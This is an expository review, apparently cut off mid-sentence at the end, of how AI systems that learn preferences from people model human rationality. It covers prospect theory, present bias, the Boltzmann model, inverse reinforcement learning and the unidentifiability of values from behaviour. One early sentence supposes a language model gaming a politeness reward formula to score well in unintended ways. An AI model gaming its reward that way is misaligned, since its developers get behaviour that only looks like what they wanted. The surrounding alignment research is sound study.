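# Using experimental behavioural data to model human rationality in AI systems that learn from people

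## Rational choice, known departures from it, and two kinds of data

Many AI systems learn what people want from what people choose. A video service logs the clips its users open, a navigation app can study the routes drivers take, and language model companies pay people to pick the better of two answers. A record of people's choices does not directly show what they want, so designers have to assume a rule that links the two. The usual rule is that people mostly choose what is best for them and occasionally make mistakes. Psychologists and economists have tested that rule since the 1950s and have found departures regular enough to write down as formulas. Some AI researchers now build those formulas into systems that learn from people.

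### Expected utility and the common ratio effect

The classical standard for choice under risk is expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes to the person (their utilities), each multiplied by its probability. A rational person takes the option with the highest total. In their survey *(Ir)rationality in AI*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) reserve "perfect rationality" for an agent that maximizes expected utility with every action. They find no single definition of rationality that serves every purpose, and they think it more realistic to expect people to settle for the first option that is good enough. Most experiments on risk still measure choices against expected utility. A bias is a systematic departure from it, whereas random errors have no consistent direction.

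The theory leaves tastes alone. A cautious person and a gambler can both satisfy it. What it restricts is how one choice fits with another, and a pair of simple choices is enough to test it:

- A: 3,000 for certain, or B: an 80% chance of 4,000.
- C: a 25% chance of 3,000, or D: a 20% chance of 4,000.

The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four. If "nothing" has a utility of zero, someone who prefers A to B has u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.20 × u(4,000), so they should also prefer C to D, whatever utilities they assign to the two amounts.

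Many people don't choose this way. In one of the earliest demonstrations, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, 80% of the participants took A and 65% took D (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026, *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*). This pattern is called the common ratio effect, and it is one form of a paradox that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953.

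### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky's own explanation was prospect theory, which changes the classical sum in two places. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and they distort probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on both changes. They had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure amounts over three one-hour sessions, and they fitted two curves to the answers. With the median estimates, the value function is:

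v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x, and v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x

The exponent below one means each extra dollar counts for a little less than the one before. The 2.25 is the loss-aversion coefficient. The same students would accept a coin flip that could lose them $50 only if it could also win them about $101.

The weighting function turns a stated probability p into the weight that it carries in the decision:

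w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses

Small probabilities come out too large and moderate or high ones too small. A gamble with a single prize is worth w(p) × v(x). (Gambles with several prizes need a longer formula, which applies the weighting to cumulative probabilities.)

These curves reproduce the common ratio effect. Reducing the chance of winning from certainty to 80% lowers its weight from 1 to 0.61, while reducing it from 25% to 20% lowers the weight only from 0.29 to 0.26. Option A is then worth about 1,148 and B about 898, so the model predicts that people choose A. C is worth about 334 and D about 386, so it predicts that they choose D. The parameters came from different people facing different gambles, which makes the match more impressive than if the curves had been fitted to these choices.

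### Present bias

A second well-measured departure concerns time. In the classical account a person discounts each period of delay by the same factor, δ, so two plans keep their order as the date approaches. Present bias adds one more factor, b, which shrinks everything that does not happen now:

U = u₀ + b × (δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is today's utility, u₁ is the next period's, and so on. Setting b = 1 gives the classical formula. Economists usually write b as β, a letter that machine learning researchers use for something else.

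Collins, in *Present bias examples*, offers two choices, one between $100 today and $110 next week, and the other between $100 next week and $110 in two weeks. With δ = 0.95 per week and utility equal to dollars, a person without present bias values the $110 next week at $104.50 and waits for the larger amount in both choices. With b = 0.938, the $110 next week is worth $98.02, so the person takes the $100 today. In the second choice, b multiplies both amounts, giving values of $89.11 and $93.12, so the person plans to wait. A week later, the person takes the $100 instead, because it is now available immediately.

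The value 0.938 is the average for monetary rewards in *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, which pools 86 studies and corrects for selective reporting. For other rewards the average is 0.750, which indicates a much stronger present bias. The idea of present bias is old, but O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, date its influence on economics to David Laibson's 1994 dissertation.

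### From choices to a reward function

A learning system represents what a person wants as a reward function, a rule that gives every outcome or action a number. Reward functions are hard to write by hand. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the example of a language model that should always be polite, where almost any formula for politeness would let the model score well in some unintended way. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function from behaviour instead. It looks for reward functions that would explain the behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward.

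To infer what a person wants from their choices, an AI system needs a model of the person, meaning an assumed rule that turns wants and beliefs into choices. The system uses this model to work out how probable the observed choices would be under each candidate reward function, and favours the candidates that make those choices likely. If it assumes a different model, it can infer different wants from the same choices.

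Developers of language models use a version of this called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developers train a second network, the reward model, to score answers so that the preferred ones usually score higher. They then adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that this method and inverse reinforcement learning both assume that people approximately maximise a reward.

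### The Boltzmann model

"Approximately" usually has a precise meaning. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of a choice c is proportional to e^(β × R(c)), where R(c) is its reward, or its expected utility if the outcome is uncertain. For two options the formula becomes:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × [R(A) − R(B)]))

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably a person chooses the better option. If A is better by one unit of reward, the person chooses it 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3, approaching 100% as β grows. A larger difference in reward has the same effect as a larger β, so people make large mistakes less often than small ones.

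*Human irrationality* (2021) describes the Boltzmann model as the most popular model of random error in reward inference. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) still uses it, applying it to people who are finding out what they like. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a principled argument for the model. It considers a person who gets within some fixed distance of the best possible reward on average. Of the many patterns of choice that satisfy this condition, the Boltzmann formula is the one with maximum entropy, which means it adds no further assumption about how the person chooses.

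The Boltzmann model leaves out systematic bias. For a given β, the probability of an error depends only on how much worse the chosen option is, and when β is above zero, the better option is always the more likely choice. Suppose a bias leads people to pick the worse of two options 70% of the time. A system that fits the model with β = 1 will infer that the worse option is better by 0.85 units, and more data of the same kind will strengthen that inference.

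The Boltzmann model also assumes that errors are independent of one another. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) give the example of a commuter who can walk to work by several routes and takes route A four days in a row, although route B is the shortest. If the reward function is known and fixed, the model still predicts route B for the fifth day with high confidence, because it treats the four detours as unrelated errors. Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the formula to whole habits of behaviour, so that each observed choice is evidence about the habit. This predicted real players' behaviour in the cooking game Overcooked far better than the standard model did, but it still relies on people being close to optimal most of the time.

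Boltzmann noise can explain some of the common ratio effect, but not all of it. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, and smaller differences lead to more errors. If 80% of people choose A over B, the formula predicts that 59% will choose C over D, even if they depart from expected utility only by random error. But the predicted share cannot fall below half, and in the 1979 experiment 35% chose C.

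Differences in people's preferences complicate the argument. Echenique and Tserenjigmid describe a population in which two thirds of people favour A and C, choosing A every time but C only half the time, while everyone else always chooses B and D. A then gets 67% of choices and C gets 33%, so noise reverses the majority. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues argued further for the role of noise in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024). They asked 900 people online to name amounts that would make the options equally attractive, and found no systematic common ratio preference.

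Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that such valuations can mislead when people are risk-averse, and that a reversal in the majority's choice is a more reliable sign. Of 143 earlier experimental designs, 41% show such a reversal in the expected direction and 7% in the opposite direction. In the 2024 experiments, 10% show a reversal in each direction.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues provide better evidence in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, because they had the same 115 people make each choice 11 times and timed the answers. People decide faster when one option is clearly better for them, so choices and response times together can reveal a preference without any assumption about the shape of the noise. The method was conclusive in almost 90% of cases, and reversals were common among those. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues agree that the older data had not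 settled the matter. I read the dispute as showing that noise inflates the effect but a real preference remains, at least for many people and some amounts.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) compares three ways of inferring rewards from biased behaviour: leaving the Boltzmann model's β at 1, fitting β first, and using the true model of the bias. Fitting β helps, but a tuned Boltzmann model cannot always capture a systematic bias. For short-sighted behaviour, the fitted β stayed much the same across reward functions. It varied more for over-optimistic behaviour, so a value fitted in one setting is less useful in another.

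This problem is called misspecification, which means that the process that produced the data lies outside the set of models the system can fit. Skalse and Abate proved that the Boltzmann model tolerates at least moderate misspecification. But none of the three standard models, including Boltzmann, tolerates a wrong discount factor, and present bias is a departure from rational choice in how people discount. One response is to build known biases into the model, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that any list of them may omit an important one, and behaviour alone cannot separate a person's wants from their errors.

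### Experiments and everyday records

Experimental data are choices people make in situations that a researcher has designed and deliberately varied. The researcher knows the prizes, odds and options, and can change one while holding the others fixed. For example, the researcher can divide two probabilities by four, a change that rarely occurs so cleanly in everyday life. In a known-reward task, the researcher also sets the person's goal, and so can tell when a choice is an error.

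Experimental data come from narrow and artificial settings. The famous parameters of prospect theory come from 25 students, each paid $25 regardless of their choices. Tversky and Kahneman defended the flat fee by arguing that the main violations of expected utility appear with and without payment for performance, but they acknowledged that the sums in such experiments are generally small relative to people's incomes. They also gave 156 money managers a related pair of bets on the Dow Jones index, and 53% violated expected utility in the predicted way, so the findings are not limited to students.

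How often a bias appears also depends on the choices experimenters give people. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, re-examined 14,909 observations from 39 articles and found that the design of the experiment systematically affects whether the effect appears. Echenique and Tserenjigmid tested 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities on a hypothetical person who follows prospect theory exactly, and only 383, about one in ten, produced a reversal. An experiment can therefore establish that a bias exists and what form it takes, but it provides little evidence of how often the bias matters in everyday life. Estimates of present bias also vary with study design. An earlier version of the meta-analysis, with Wang as corresponding author, traced differences between studies to factors including the type of reward, the method of payment and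 whether the data came from a laboratory or the field.

Observational data are records of ordinary life, where nobody assigned the options. They can cover millions of choices with real consequences, but they lack most of what an experimenter knows. Laidlaw and Dragan's commuter example specifies that only the length of the walk matters and that route B is the shortest. A phone's location history would show the same four walks along route A without that background. The commuter might be dropping a child at school, or might never have heard of route B. A navigation app should respond differently in these two cases, because the first reflects a want and the second a gap in knowledge.

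Data are experimental when a researcher assigned the options, even if the dataset contains a hundred thousand choices. With either kind of data, predicting accurately what someone will do does not establish what they want. Laidlaw and Dragan contrast reward-based models with imitation learning, which trains a network on large amounts of behaviour to predict the next action. Such a network would soon predict route A for the fifth day, probably correctly, but that would not show whether the app should recommend route A.

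Designers of a system that learns from people must decide how to combine the two sources when they build and test it. Experiments can show what form an error takes, and everyday records can show how people behave at scale and with their own money and time at stake. But a bias measured with small gambles may be stronger or weaker in a shop or on a phone, and a model that fits the records better may only have become better at predicting mistakes. Designers therefore need to know which experimental findings hold outside the experiment, when in training to use them, and what evidence would show that the system has come closer to what a person wants. They also need to know whether a given departure from expected utility is a mistake, because that determines whether the system should correct for it.

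## Inferring what a procrastinator wants

People often put off things they care about, which makes procrastination a hard test for a system that infers what people want from their choices. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, the AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans describe a woman called Alice, who must finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, within nine days to earn a reward. Each day she can wait, which doesn't affect her reward directly, or work, which takes away 1 unit immediately and later earns her R units. The R units are reduced by a tiny amount that grows with each day of delay, since it is better to submit a paper early. Alice waits for eight days and does the work on the ninth. The system is given the amounts she loses by working and by delaying, and has to infer R, the value she places on finishing.

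### Two models of Alice

Steinhardt and Evans compared two models of Alice. The "Optimal" model is the Boltzmann model with an unknown amount of noise. The "Possibly Discounting" model adds the possibility that Alice discounts hyperbolically. Hyperbolic discounting is a form of present bias that gives a reward d days away the weight 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means more impatience. With either model, the system updates its estimate of R after every choice.

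After six days of waiting, the system with the Optimal model assigns a very high probability to R being less than 1, meaning that the task is not worth the effort to Alice. A rational person gains nothing by putting the work off. If finishing is worth the effort, she does best to work on day one, because the same effort earns slightly less on every later day, and otherwise she should never start. Noise might make a person who cares wait some of the time, but it is unlikely to make her wait all six days. Under the Boltzmann model, nobody takes the worse of two options more than half the time, so someone who ought to be working would wait six days in a row with a probability of at most 1 in 64. Someone who doesn't care would almost certainly wait all six days if the noise is low.

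Then Alice works on day nine, which a person who doesn't care has no reason to do. The only explanation left in the Optimal model is a high level of noise, meaning she chose more or less at random throughout. Random choices reveal nothing about what she wants, so the estimate of R returns to roughly its value before day one, even though she has completed the task. An assistant that relied on the estimate from day six might already have cancelled her reminders.

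With the Possibly Discounting model, the system never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care. A small calculation shows how she can care and still wait. Suppose that R is 2.6, k is 1 and the reward arrives the day after the work, and ignore the tiny cost of delay:

- Working today is worth −1 + 2.6/2 = 0.30 to her.
- Working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.6/3 = 0.37.

She therefore plans to work tomorrow. The next day the calculation comes out the same, and she puts it off again. On day nine she can't delay any longer, and 0.30 is better than nothing, so she works. She values the reward at more than two and a half times the effort of the work, yet she behaves in exactly the way that looked like indifference.

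### Adding false beliefs and temptation

In that calculation Alice is naive, meaning she does not foresee her own impatience. A sophisticated Alice, who does foresee it, would finish on day three with the same R and k. She would realise that if she let day three pass she would not start until day six, which is worth only 0.27 to her when she decides. People with the same wants and the same impatience can therefore behave quite differently.

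False beliefs also make it harder to infer what someone wants. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A system that assumes people know everything relevant might infer that this person wanted a walk. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, deal with both problems by inferring preferences, beliefs and time inconsistency together. They describe a person by the utility of each outcome, the person's beliefs about the world, a planning type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), the discount parameter k and the amount of noise. Their program goes through a grid of combinations, calculates how likely the observed actions are under each one, and returns a probability for every combination, so it keeps all the explanations that fit.

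The simulated people walk around a small map looking for a meal. One person takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there. This is a poor choice even for someone who wanted doughnuts, because another branch of the same shop was closer to the starting point. The program infers either that the person's choices are very noisy or that the person is a naive planner who prefers the café but can still be tempted by doughnuts. Another person reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. This looks like a sophisticated planner avoiding temptation, but if a noodle shop on the longer route is closed, the person may instead have wanted noodles and not known about the closure.

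Evans and colleagues asked human observers to interpret the same walks. In one experiment, 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information and had already seen the walker choose the café twice. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In another, 71 people without this information wrote their own explanations. The same three kinds of explanation ranked highest for the people and the program, with false beliefs and simple preferences ahead of time inconsistency in both rankings.

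The last experiment tested whether people would infer a preference for the place the walker visited less often. Fifty people saw the same walker eat twice at the doughnut chain and once at the café, taking the detour on the café visit. The program gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the people judged that the walker did. A version of the program that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the detour as noise.

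The match between 59% and 54% is less impressive than it looks, because the first figure is a degree of belief and the second is a share of people. With a margin of error of seven points, the 54% is also not clearly a majority. The result does count against the idea that observers simply tally choices, since a tally favours doughnuts by two to one. A bigger limitation is that people misread one another, so agreement with observers is a weak test of whether an inference is right. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

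### Three explanations of the same behaviour

In both studies, researchers gave the system a short list of biases to consider. A system without such a list cannot learn a person's biases and wants together from behaviour alone, however large the record, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat a person as a reward function and a "planner", their term for the model of the person. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

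Their proof uses three very simple pairs. Applied to Alice, they look like this:

| Planner | What Alice wants |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational: she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | A reward of 1 for each action she actually takes (waiting on days one to eight, working on day nine) and 0 for anything else |
| Perfectly anti-rational: she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | A reward of −1 for each action she actually takes and 0 for anything else |
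| Indifferent: she acts the same way whatever the rewards are | A reward of 0 for everything |

All three predict that Alice will wait for eight days and then work. The pair most people would favour, in which she wants to finish and is impatient, predicts the same behaviour.

More data about the person's behaviour cannot show which explanation in each pair is correct, because both always predict the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system already knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

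This ambiguity is worse than the one researchers already knew about, in which many reward functions can explain the same behaviour even when the planner is known. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), an expert's behaviour determines the reward function only up to a "potential", an amount attached to each situation that can change without changing what the expert does. Watching a person in enough different environments can resolve much of that ambiguity if the person is known to be rational, but it may resolve none of it if the person's rationality is unknown. The possible harm is also large. Whatever policy an AI system follows without that knowledge, there is some reward function under which its shortfall from the best result is at least half the largest shortfall that any policy could have under any reward function.

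When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits can generate the person's behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each pair in the table adds only a few lines of code to the behaviour. The rational pair, for instance, adds a rule that gives 1 point for doing what Alice does and another that picks the action with the most points. The three pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits can be.

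Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a reasonable explanation is more complex. It has to record how strong each bias is and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They offer this as a conjecture, and it is the weaker half of their case, because human behaviour is complicated too and the shortest program that generates it might use a person's real wants and biases.

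Even then, choosing the simplest explanation could not distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. If we take the reasonable account of Alice and reverse both her reward function and the planner, so that the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the behaviour is unchanged. Armstrong points out in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* that the reversed pair needs only two extra minus signs. On the reversed account, Alice wants the paper to stay unfinished but fails to keep it that way, and a system that acted on this account would try to stop her from finishing.

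Developers use regularisation, which penalises complicated models during training, rather than Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's post, notes that the proof does not clearly extend to every regularisation technique, although he thinks it suggests that they would fail too. Armstrong and Mindermann checked two complexity measures that also count running time, and the problem remained. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table but allow mixtures of them.

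### Ninety-nine dull days

In practice no system has a complete record of what a person would do, and developers usually choose between models by how well they predict. Steinhardt and Evans show how this can lead developers to choose a model that is wrong about what the person wants. In their example, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model on which the person simply enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but if it gets the timing of just two days wrong, it scores 98%, lower than the first model. The one day that reveals the goal has little effect on the average, and the effect shrinks as the plan gets longer. The problem is worse with cross-sectional data, which covers many people briefly, than with panel data, which follows the same people over time, because cross-sectional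 data may never link the boring days to the goal.

A more detailed record of behaviour might favour the right model. For example, someone studying for an exam concentrates on the topics that will come up, and a model that includes the exam could predict which topics they study. Steinhardt and Evans agree but doubt that this always holds. They note that language models that treated text as little more than a sequence of words had long predicted it better than models built on grammatical structure.

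A change in circumstances gives a more useful test. If a shortcut to the goal appears, the person will take it, while the model based on enjoyment predicts that they will keep doing the boring work. Designers could look for or create such moments and give them more weight than routine days.

Even this has a limit. Steinhardt and Evans describe a long-term smoker, Bob, who would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he denies the health risks or feels sure he would relapse. A model in which he values smoking would correctly predict his behaviour in a wide range of situations, including ones nobody has observed. Steinhardt and Evans would still expect an assistant not to offer him cigarettes at random moments. They don't think this would impose someone else's values on Bob, because his continued smoking doesn't show that he values it.

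### Assumptions that can decide

Choosing between explanations of the same behaviour requires a claim that observation alone cannot supply, about what people are likely to want or what counts as approximately rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. People rely on such assumptions whenever they judge that a friend has made a mistake. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Other assumptions concern which wants should prevail when they conflict, for example that moral values matter more than tastes.

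One assumption about how people's choices relate to their wants, mentioned by Steinhardt and Evans, is that the more time and effort people put into a decision, the closer it tends to come to their real values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* instead assumes that a person's choices improve with experience, and proves that a system can then recover the reward function in some settings but not in others. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider treating biases as a sensible use of limited thinking time, an idea related to resource rationality, but they judge it extremely difficult to apply.

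*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) describes a graduate student who loses sleep to meet a deadline and then misses it. The student may have wanted to finish earlier and underestimated the work, or may have wanted to finish even later and overestimated it. The Boltzmann model gives no reason to choose between these readings. But psychologists have found that people tend to underestimate how long tasks take (the planning fallacy), which favours the first reading.

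People disagree about how many such assumptions a system needs. One commenter on Armstrong's post argued that obvious cases rule out the absurd pairs. The commenter's example was a man who uses a kitchen knife to make a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself, which shows that he is not anti-rational. Armstrong agreed that any particular pair is easy to reject, but said that a vast number of others remain, and that anyone who excludes enough of them ends up writing out the person's values by hand. The commenter still thought that simple constraints, checked against a large dataset, might be enough.

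A few assumptions were enough for Alice because the system had only one unknown number to infer about her wants. It already knew the disutility of the work, and its list of planners included no anti-rational or indifferent ones. A fuller picture of someone's wants involves many unknown numbers, and then even a correct account of their impatience may not be enough. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a gym membership. Buying it has a utility of −1, exercising −16 and the later benefit 30, with the hyperbolic weights used above and k = 1. Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks attractive. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. A naive person buys the membership and goes home, while a sophisticated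 one never buys it. A resolute person, who sticks to the original plan, buys it and exercises.

An assistant has to decide which of these preferences to serve, and the behaviour doesn't show whether the earlier or the later one should count. Suppose its designers have it plan for the person using ordinary, consistent discounting. Skalse and Abate proved that in nearly all environments, a hyperbolic discounter's behaviour fits reward functions that call for different plans under consistent discounting, unless the two ways of discounting happen to agree over the first step. This holds even with unlimited data and a correct model of the discounting. If the assumed discount rate is also slightly wrong, the inferred reward function can be very wrong, according to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

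The uncertainty is much smaller when the person's goal is known. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares how economists and AI researchers approach the problem, gives the example of a server in a game, who gets a reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. If the reward is known and there are some reasonable restrictions on what the server might believe, the server's choices can reveal those beliefs. Experimenters can create the same conditions by giving people a task with a known reward.

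## Learning how people err from tasks with known rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from the errors they make. Several research groups have used tasks with known rewards to get around this limit. They first learn how people's choices in these tasks differ from the best ones. They then assume that people err in the same way elsewhere, and use the learned pattern of errors to infer what people want when the reward is unknown.

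### From points to preferences

The simplest version learns only the rationality parameter β. Suppose a person in an experiment repeatedly chooses between two options, one worth 1 point more than the other, and picks the better one 73% of the time. In the Boltzmann model, the logarithm of the odds of picking the better option equals β times the difference in reward. Here the odds are 0.73 to 0.27, and their logarithm is about 1, so β is about 1.

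The same person then books train seats, with no points attached, and picks the window seat 88% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.88/0.12 is about 2. Dividing by β = 1 implies that the window seat is worth about 2 points more to this person. If the designers had skipped the experiment and assumed β = 2, they would have inferred a difference of about 1 point.

The window seat ranks first under both values of β, but the size of the difference matters when a system weighs it against something else. If reserving a window seat costs the equivalent of 1.5 points, an assistant should reserve one if the difference is 2 but not if it is 1. The size also matters when a system combines several people's choices, because a careful person and a careless one can have the same preference but choose the window seat at different rates.

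Designers can treat systematic errors in the same way. If people in the experiment often took a smaller reward because it came immediately, the designers could include that tendency in their model of the person and give less weight to similar choices elsewhere.

One of the method's two assumptions is that people pursue the reward the researcher set. A player who is bored, or who enjoys crashing the spaceship, will look worse at the game than they are. Chan, Critch and Dragan point out in *Human irrationality* that asking people to state their rewards does not remove the problem, since biases can affect those statements too.

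The other assumption is that errors carry over from one task to another. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, assume that people plan the same way in sufficiently similar tasks. They call this a strong assumption, because people may have special rules of thumb for particular tasks.

Even when both assumptions hold, a researcher can misidentify the error. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) looks at experiments in which people choose repeatedly between two options with unknown chances of paying out. Researchers had fitted a standard learning formula to such choices and concluded that people learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones, and more from outcomes that confirm their choice. But the same biases appear when the formula is fitted to the choices of a simulated learner that uses the evidence correctly. That learner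 changes its estimates less and less as evidence builds up, whereas the formula's learning rates are constant. A designer who relied on the formula could correct for a bias that people don't have.

### Mistaken beliefs about a spacecraft

Some errors come from a wrong idea of what an action will do, as when a driver skids on an icy road. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, treat people who make such errors as nearly rational given what they believe their actions will do. Their algorithm takes a person's actions in tasks with known rewards and searches for beliefs about each action's effects that would have made the person's choices good ones.

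One task is not enough to identify a player's beliefs. If the player always heads for the same target, the belief that every key leads there would explain everything the player does. With several targets, one set of beliefs has to explain all the attempts.

Reddy and colleagues first tested the algorithm on simulated players who had mixed up the four direction keys on a 7-by-7 grid. It recovered the mix-up more accurately as the number of targets grew, though recovery was harder when the mix-up differed from square to square. They then tried to infer rewards from such players' moves. This worked when they used the learned beliefs about the keys, but not when they assumed that the players understood them. Learning the beliefs and the rewards together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first, which is good evidence for separating the two steps.

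Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could stand in nine places, each a separate task. The players crashed often and flew as though they underestimated gravity. Their play was best explained by a belief that the game ran more slowly than it did.

Reddy and colleagues used these beliefs to help the players. At each key press, a program worked out what position and speed the craft would have reached in the slower game, and chose the action that would bring it closest to them in the real game. Each person played 45 rounds with help and 45 without. With help, they had significantly more successful landings and significantly fewer crashes. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

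The program that helped each player had learned from the unaided rounds of earlier players. When the researchers later fitted a model to that player's own unaided rounds, they got the same model. In this game, at least, a model of some people's errors also applied to others.

The study is weaker evidence about what the players believed. The help also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft may be easier to land whatever the player believes. Nobody could check the learned beliefs against the real ones, and the researchers tested reward inference only on simulated players. They also assumed that a player's beliefs stay fixed, although people improve with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* notes that other work on modelling people's errors also assumes that their behaviour stays fixed.

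### Learning the whole planner

Reddy and colleagues assumed that the errors came from false beliefs. Shah and colleagues tried to learn a person's whole way of planning from data, without assuming a type of error in advance.

The researchers represented the planner as a neural network that takes a map and the rewards on it, and returns the probability of each move from each square. The network is differentiable, meaning a program can calculate how a small change in any of its inputs or internal numbers would change its output. When the researchers knew the rewards, they could therefore adjust the network until its moves matched the person's. When they didn't know the rewards, they kept the network fixed and adjusted the rewards until the moves matched.

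The people were simulated, which gave the researchers the true rewards and as many examples as they needed. They moved around 14-by-14 grids with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties, and their moves sometimes slipped sideways. There were six types:

- an optimal planner
- a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, like the two versions of Alice
- a myopic planner, who could see only nearby rewards
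- an overconfident planner, who underestimated the risk of slipping
- an underconfident planner, who overestimated it

Each type also came in a version with Boltzmann noise.

Shah and colleagues compared two ways of learning the planner. In the known-reward variant, they trained the network on 7,000 examples with known rewards and then inferred the rewards for 1,000 more. In the near-optimal variant, they knew none of the rewards and assumed instead that people plan fairly well. They first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the estimated rewards together to fit the biased behaviour.

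For comparison, the researchers also trained the network on a fixed assumption, either that people are optimal or that they follow the Boltzmann model. The score is the percentage of the maximum possible reward that an assistant would earn by planning perfectly for the inferred rewards. In the last row, an exact calculation of near-optimal planning replaces the network.

| Method | Six types without noise | Six types with noise | All twelve |
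|---|---|---|---|
| Assume people are optimal | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Assume the Boltzmann model | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learn the planner, assuming near-optimality | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact calculation, no learning of biases | 96% | 48% | 72% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than either fixed assumption. Knowing some of the rewards helped less than one might expect, and for the overconfident planners the known-reward variant did worse than the near-optimal one. Shah and colleagues suggest that the near-optimal variant benefited from starting with a network that already planned well.

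The network also planned imperfectly. For the optimal type, the known-reward variant scored 87% and the exact calculation 98%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using a network was much larger than the benefit of learning people's biases. Their figures support this only when people's behaviour had no noise. With noise, the exact calculation did far worse than either learned planner, scoring 9% on the noisy version of the optimal type. The loss also depended on the planning networks available in 2019, and Shah and colleagues expected better ones to reduce it.

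Their appendix shows that a method can predict behaviour well and still infer rewards badly. In one test, the network learned the planner and the rewards together without first learning to plan well. It then predicted 72% of the optimal planner's moves on maps with the same rewards but different walls, more than any other method, yet the rewards it had inferred earned only 3% of the maximum. The exact calculation predicted 26% of the moves and earned 98%. Part of the reason is that several moves are often equally good, so a method can have the right rewards and still guess the wrong move. A developer who chose between these methods by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the network, despite its poor inference of the rewards.

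*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses behaviour from tasks with known rewards to train a system that maps behaviour directly to rewards, without an explicit model of the person. Designers don't have to choose a type of bias, but people's errors in the training tasks still have to resemble their errors in the new ones.

### Recovering hidden payoffs from real players

*From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (Noti, 2021) tested reward inference on real people. The data came from an earlier experiment with 12 simple games, run in 108 sessions with eight players and 200 rounds each. In each game, one player chooses up or down, the other chooses left or right, and a table of eight payoffs determines what each receives. Noti hid one payoff at a time, estimated it from how often people made each choice, and compared the estimate with the true value. This comparison requires an experiment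 because in records of real auctions, for instance, nobody knows the bidders' true values.

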